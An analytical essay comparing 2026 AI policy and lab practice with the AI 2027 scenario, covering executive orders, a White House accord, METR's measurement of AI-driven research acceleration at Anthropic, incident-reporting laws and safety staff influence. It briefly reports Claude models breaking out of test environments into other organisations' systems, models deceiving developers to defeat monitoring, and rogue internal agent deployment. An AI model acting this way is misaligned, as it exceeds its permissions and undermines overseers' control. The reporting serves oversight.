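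Under the order, federal agencies must strengthen their own systems against AI-assisted attacks. Labs can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). As part of this process, the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks. Classification keeps dangerous test questions away from attackers but makes it harder for outsiders to check how a model did.

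CAISI had announced its 40 evaluations a month before the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks CAISI when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The order added the president's backing, a role for the NSA and a stated length of time.

Thirty days is a long wait for a lab whose rivals are at most two months behind, and the order doesn't stop a lab from skipping the review or releasing a model before the 30 days end. BGR, whose analyst had been counsel to Vice President Vance, expected some disagreement about the length but considered the voluntary framework a workable start. Skadden, a law firm, advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. It probably wouldn't have done so if it expected labs to ignore the request without consequences.

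The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September. In October, Reuters reported a move of testing officials to the White House. This would bring them closer to the president but would not give them power to stop a release.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. New York and California had passed laws on frontier models, and California's includes some reporting on internal use. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, so the administration was opposing at least one state's AI law while asking labs to cooperate voluntarily.

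Ten days after Trump signed the order, the federal government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest action of the summer. The case shows that Washington can get a frontier model withdrawn quickly. It is weaker evidence about models that a lab keeps to itself, because export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, and there is much less to restrict when a model has no customers.

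### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

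- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord goes further than the June order because its controls apply during training, so they cover models that a lab has not released and may never release. The accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not accidentally hack into other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

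None of the four layers includes a government official, and the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarized the terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

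A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That may deter companies, given how quickly Trump turned the federal government against Anthropic in February over its Pentagon contract. But outsiders would first have to learn of the breach, and the accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's own board.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

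Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company misleads customers about its safeguards, but it is much less suited to a dangerous model that no customer has used. The subpoenaed documents could still reveal incidents inside a lab. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the commission has found that a company broke the law.

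In *AI 2027*, Congress subpoenas OpenBrain in October 2027. The real demands came from a regulator a year earlier and concerned a narrower question.

| Federal measure | Status | Hold over the labs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | In effect with five companies | Labs take part by choice |
| Executive Order 14409, June | In force | Federal agencies must act, but labs choose whether to offer early access |
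| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July | Compulsory |
| Framework for Congress, June | Discussion draft | None unless it becomes law |
| White House accord, September | Signed by six companies | No legal force |
| FTC investigation | Under way since the summer | Companies must supply evidence |

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to do more than this. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in only four years, AI models had gone from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' software.

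On 12 September he published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety a few days earlier, and in July many AI company employees had signed an open letter asking for government help in pacing the technology.

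Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all wrote on social media that they agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times, 2026). The four biggest labs had all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel. He signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay.

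The September plan had three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

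*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the labs. It would also limit the speed of frontier AI development as a whole and prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. The government could block risky training. After a lab finished a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one.

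Unlike the voluntary review in the June order, the waiting period would restrict what a lab does with a model in-house. In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and uses thousands of copies of it to develop Agent-3 by March. A 90-day wait would have kept Agent-2 from starting that work until April, giving evaluators three months to look for signs that it was unsafe.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Critics who want a pause could reply that Anthropic has a financial interest in this judgement.

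### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it covers, usually by keeping out competitors. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Anthropic's rivals had given up very little by endorsing a slower pace in a social media post, and a law with waiting periods and a power to block training would burden them much more.

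Sacks has a reasonable point about fixed costs, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay for auditors and evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. If the law slowed every lab equally, it could also keep the labs in their current order. Amodei says openly that he prefers Anthropic to be ahead. He argues that a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

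The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. Only a lab with a much stronger model would have to wait, and that would usually be the leader. If the top American labs are still within about two months of one another, the nearest rival could catch up during a wait of 60 to 90 days. Small companies that train nothing near the frontier would not have to wait. The charge of self-interest may fit some parts of an eventual law and not others, depending on details such as how the law defines "much stronger" and whether small developers must pay evaluators' fees.

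A company may also risk little by calling for regulation when the president is known to oppose it. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without a law requiring them, which is evidence against this explanation. But it had not adopted every restriction in the plan, and it described its voluntary actions only as first steps.

### Who asks for rules, and who resists

In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027, but OpenBrain, the leading company, has enough support from the president to avoid it. In 2026, Anthropic, which was at or near the front, made the most detailed request for regulation, and the heads of its main rivals supported at least the general idea.

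The size of the lead probably explains much of the difference. OpenBrain is about six months ahead, so almost any slowdown would shrink a lead it could otherwise keep. A lab that is one month ahead may want to slow down but could lose its lead if it does so alone, and a rule that applies to every lab solves that problem. Anthropic also had no presidential protection to lose, since Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

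The scenario came closer to predicting the president's position. In both the story and reality, the White House declined to slow the labs down. Its main motive in the story is the race with China, while in September Trump also dismissed the concerns as exaggerated. The scenario sets this episode seven months from now, and a lab that pulls far ahead by then might stop asking for limits.

The two governments also had more contact over AI safety than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August 2027, without success. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let each side warn the other after something went wrong, but it would not limit what either side builds.

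### Nationalisation and joint control

In the scenario's February 2027, a staffer gives the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry argue that taking over OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he decides against it. In May 2026 Sacks, an adviser with a background in the industry, reportedly objected to the first draft of the executive order and helped to stop it. That draft was far milder than nationalisation.

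As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of any step towards nationalising a frontier lab. The closest was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's model without restrictions. He did not seek to own or manage the company. Discussions like those in the memo could have taken place without anyone outside the White House knowing.

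There was also no joint committee on which officials vote, as they do at OpenBrain. The committee in the September accord consists of a company's own directors. Embedded evaluators would see much of what the officials at OpenBrain see, but would have no vote on the lab's decisions.

In the story, the government demands joint control only after a leaked warning about a dangerous internal model causes a public backlash. The Axios report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models was a somewhat similar warning, but 12 days later no joint committee had followed. The story sets these events in October 2027, so the prediction is not yet due.

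## How labs used their own models, and what outsiders could check, 2025 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best models for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic also used its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, for AI research, and its researchers worked with it for a month before the public learned that it existed.

It was harder to establish how much this sped up research. The first careful trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down. In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence for that conclusion from the public.

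### METR's trials of coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers. They completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

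The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

This is weak evidence about frontier labs in 2026, whose staff use much stronger models. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because most later evidence from inside labs comes from staff estimates of how much AI helps them.

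METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and this time AI cut their time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. AI cut the new recruits' time by 4%, and that interval also included a slowdown.

METR (2026) considered these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most,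 so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's survey of its technical staff gave a median speed-up of 2x for coding. The AI Futures Project thought this implied a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole, because computing power for experiments also limits progress. Individual estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain in productivity, with a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026).

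Estimates of how much AI helps also depend on what a survey asks. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents reported a median speedup of 3x, but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to finish ten minor tasks in a day works much faster but doesn't produce ten times as much value. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

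Anthropic also published figures that do not depend on its employees' memories. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

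Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase would mean for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, but every standard economic model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than 2x from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had only recently become about as good as their own. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

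Giving models research tasks provides more direct evidence. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up was about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score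 it.

Anthropic found less evidence that Claude can choose its own direction. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone off course, then asked various models for a better next step. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model the previous November. The rise shows improvement from one model to the next. But because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor and used a Claude model as the judge, the results do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

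There is much less evidence about the other labs. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, which shows heavy use but not how much faster Google's research became.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

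METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and checkable answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about the size of the acceleration and would not have been surprised if it were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgement, though apparently not all.

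The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many tests. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, it suggested, other labs may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison understate Anthropic's progress. The tests are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's best models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

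Part of the acceleration was visible only inside the company, as it is in *AI 2027*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", so the acceleration came mainly from people working with AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration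 from growing over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to the assessment, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

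This reason is plausible, since a rival who knew where Anthropic was making its fastest algorithmic gains could look for gains in the same areas. But the redactions also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust its judgement on the point that matters most for the scenario. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

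METR depends on labs for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future work with companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

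The assessment is somewhat more credible because it surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

In a periodic risk report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and agreed, but mainly because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

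METR thought Anthropic's own case was inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and offered too few answer choices, and it had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

By August, Anthropic had said in the public version of its second risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

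METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but a reader could think Anthropic's acceleration was well below two, when the company was unsure whether it was above or below two.

Anthropic's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July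 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

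The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting that its current models had doubled its pace. METR's finding was about progress that had already happened. Still, Anthropic had publicly disclosed that it expected a large speed-up, which OpenBrain avoids doing in the scenario.

### The scenario's arithmetic

The AI R&D multiplier in *AI 2027* applies only to algorithmic progress, which is half of total progress. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes total progress (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast, so a multiplier of 3 doubles the overall pace. The table applies this formula to METR's figures.

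| Total progress at Anthropic | Multiplier needed | When OpenBrain has about that multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast, near METR's low figure | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Twice as fast, METR's main estimate | 3 | January 2027 |
| Three times as fast, near METR's high figure | 5 | Between March and June 2027 |

The main estimate would put Anthropic about three months ahead of OpenBrain. But METR did not measure the total used in the formula, and what it did measure needs several adjustments before it can be compared with that total.

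- **Other causes.** If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, close to Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7, and the multiplier is 2.6.
- **The baseline.** METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when AI was already helping a little, and not with an Anthropic that had no AI, so the true multiplier may be higher than the formula suggests.
- **The measure.** METR's figure describes how fast test scores rose on well-specified tasks. Scores may not rise in step with algorithmic progress, and METR was unsure how well they reflect ability in the real world.
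- **The half share.** If algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress, a multiplier of 2.5 would be enough to double the total.

Cotra similarly estimated that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. She used a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

She then estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. They also need computing power to test ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double algorithmic progress. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a progress multiplier of 2 requires four times as much labour and a multiplier of 3 requires nine times.

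Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guessed that AI might now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about 10x, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passed. Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff were about 12x.

The same model helps explain how the earlier surveys fit with a smaller speed-up in overall progress. If Anthropic's researchers did produce four times as much in March 2026, algorithmic progress would be twice as fast and total progress 1.5 times as fast. If all their work, not only coding, were twice as fast, total progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

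The scenario predicted that the leading lab's multiplier would reach 1.5 in early 2026. It is unclear whether this happened on time, because the evidence from those months is mostly staff estimates and amounts of code. Anthropic had probably reached that level by October, since even METR's low figure of 1.3, with 80% of the extra speed due to AI, gives a multiplier of about 1.5. The scenario's date for a multiplier of 3, January 2027, has not yet arrived, but METR's main estimate suggests that Anthropic was already close to it.

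### What the law requires labs to report

California has the most direct rules on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

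The public cannot obtain these summaries through California's public records law. Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The state's first public report of combined, anonymised incident details is not due until 2027.

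The law defines a catastrophe by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It does not require a lab to report how much AI speeds up its research. A lab could use AI to double the pace of its research, conclude that the risk of a catastrophe was still low, and leave the speedup out of its summary.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach but gives labs only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its requirements begin on 1 January 2027, so labs had filed no reports under it by 6 December 2026.

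The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. But these duties apply mainly to models that have reached the market. An explanatory passage in the act excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to what it sells and do not affect people's rights. A lab might argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research.

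Public information about how labs use their own models internally comes mainly from the labs' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and from outside assessments that the labs agree to. California's law does not require a lab to give outside evaluators access, so METR needed Anthropic's permission for the 11 weeks it spent there.

### Checks on internal agents

Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI might write code faster than people could review it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before they take effect. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service.

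Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR assess the risks from the AI agents they use internally, in a pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Unlike in the November assessment of Anthropic, METR said that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

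Later in 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then extended that monitoring.

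## What influence safety staff had, February to November 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4, but an oversight committee votes to continue because a Chinese project is only two months behind. The public learns of their warning from a leaked memo. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training, releases or internal use of some models for safety reasons. Several of their researchers also warned the public openly, some while still employed there. Nearly all the evidence about the delays comes from the companies themselves. It shows that safety concerns changed decisions, but it rarely shows who raised them or whether executives resisted them.

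The number of people working on safety is a poor guide to their influence. In *AI 2027*, safety and security staff make up a quarter of the 200 OpenBrain employees who know about Agent-2, but they lose the argument over Agent-4 because other people make the decision.

### Closures and departures

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. *AI 2027* was written with this history in mind, since one of its notes defines OpenBrain's alignment staff as whoever is working on the Superalignment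 team's problems.

More people left in February 2026, when researchers responsible for safety guardrails publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). OpenAI also disbanded its small mission alignment team that month and made the team's leader its "chief futurist".

Closing a team can mean that a company has stopped listening to it, or that its members now do similar work elsewhere in the company. The closure of the Superalignment team is stronger evidence of lost influence than most closures, because one of the team's leaders said safety was losing out to products.

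### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly softer. It said the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

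Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Many of the company's specific plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets instead of hard commitments. The company grades its own progress towards them. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains commitments related to competitors, under which the company may still delay a model if it leads the field and considers the danger significant.

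When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. This uncertainty made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act.

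Anthropic also complained that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy. It also gave "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

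According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. In an older LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic argued that the earlier policy never strictly required a pause, and doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice. If so, Anthropic gave up less in February than the headlines suggested, but it had also let people believe its promise was stronger than it was.

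The change probably weakened the position of Anthropic's safety staff. The company had hoped the old policy would act as an "internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models. Researchers who want to delay a launch can no longer point to that requirement, so they have to persuade executives each time or hope that executives want to avoid missing a public goal.

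Ambiguous evidence makes that harder. When Anthropic could not tell in 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders instead expect anyone with doubts to prove them. Anthropic has not gone that far, since it still has to explain in its risk reports how dangerous its models are and what it is doing about the danger. However, a worrying report no longer automatically leads to a pause.

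Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but Anthropic is not firmly bound by a policy it can rewrite every few weeks.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence.

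The letter starts from the labs' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and from the difficulty of predicting how much this would speed up progress (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down immediately.

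OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why agreement did not immediately lead to action. All the labs might prefer a slower race, but any lab that slowed alone would fall behind.

In the scenario, safety staff and company leaders are on opposite sides, but one chief executive signed the same letter as his employees, and many of the signatories may have worked on making models more capable. The letter is therefore good evidence of widespread concern, but weak evidence that safety staff could change a decision their leaders wanted to make. The companies also gave up little by endorsing it, because it called for government action.

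### Warnings from current and former staff

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. OpenBrain's leaders reason similarly about China.

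Two people who led safety work at Anthropic then publicly supported some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

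A lab that feared its safety staff might leak would be unlikely to let them write this under their own names. Hubinger apparently kept his job, since Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in the 24 November Axios report on unreleased models. But the staff's freedom to speak doesn't show that they had influence. Hubinger and Marks both described a company that took the danger seriously and kept building anyway.

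Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Some of Mills's sources said instead that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be right if the most senior researchers are more worried than the executives, or if the two labs differ. A leader can also believe that AI might cause human extinction and still underestimate the problems with a particular model.

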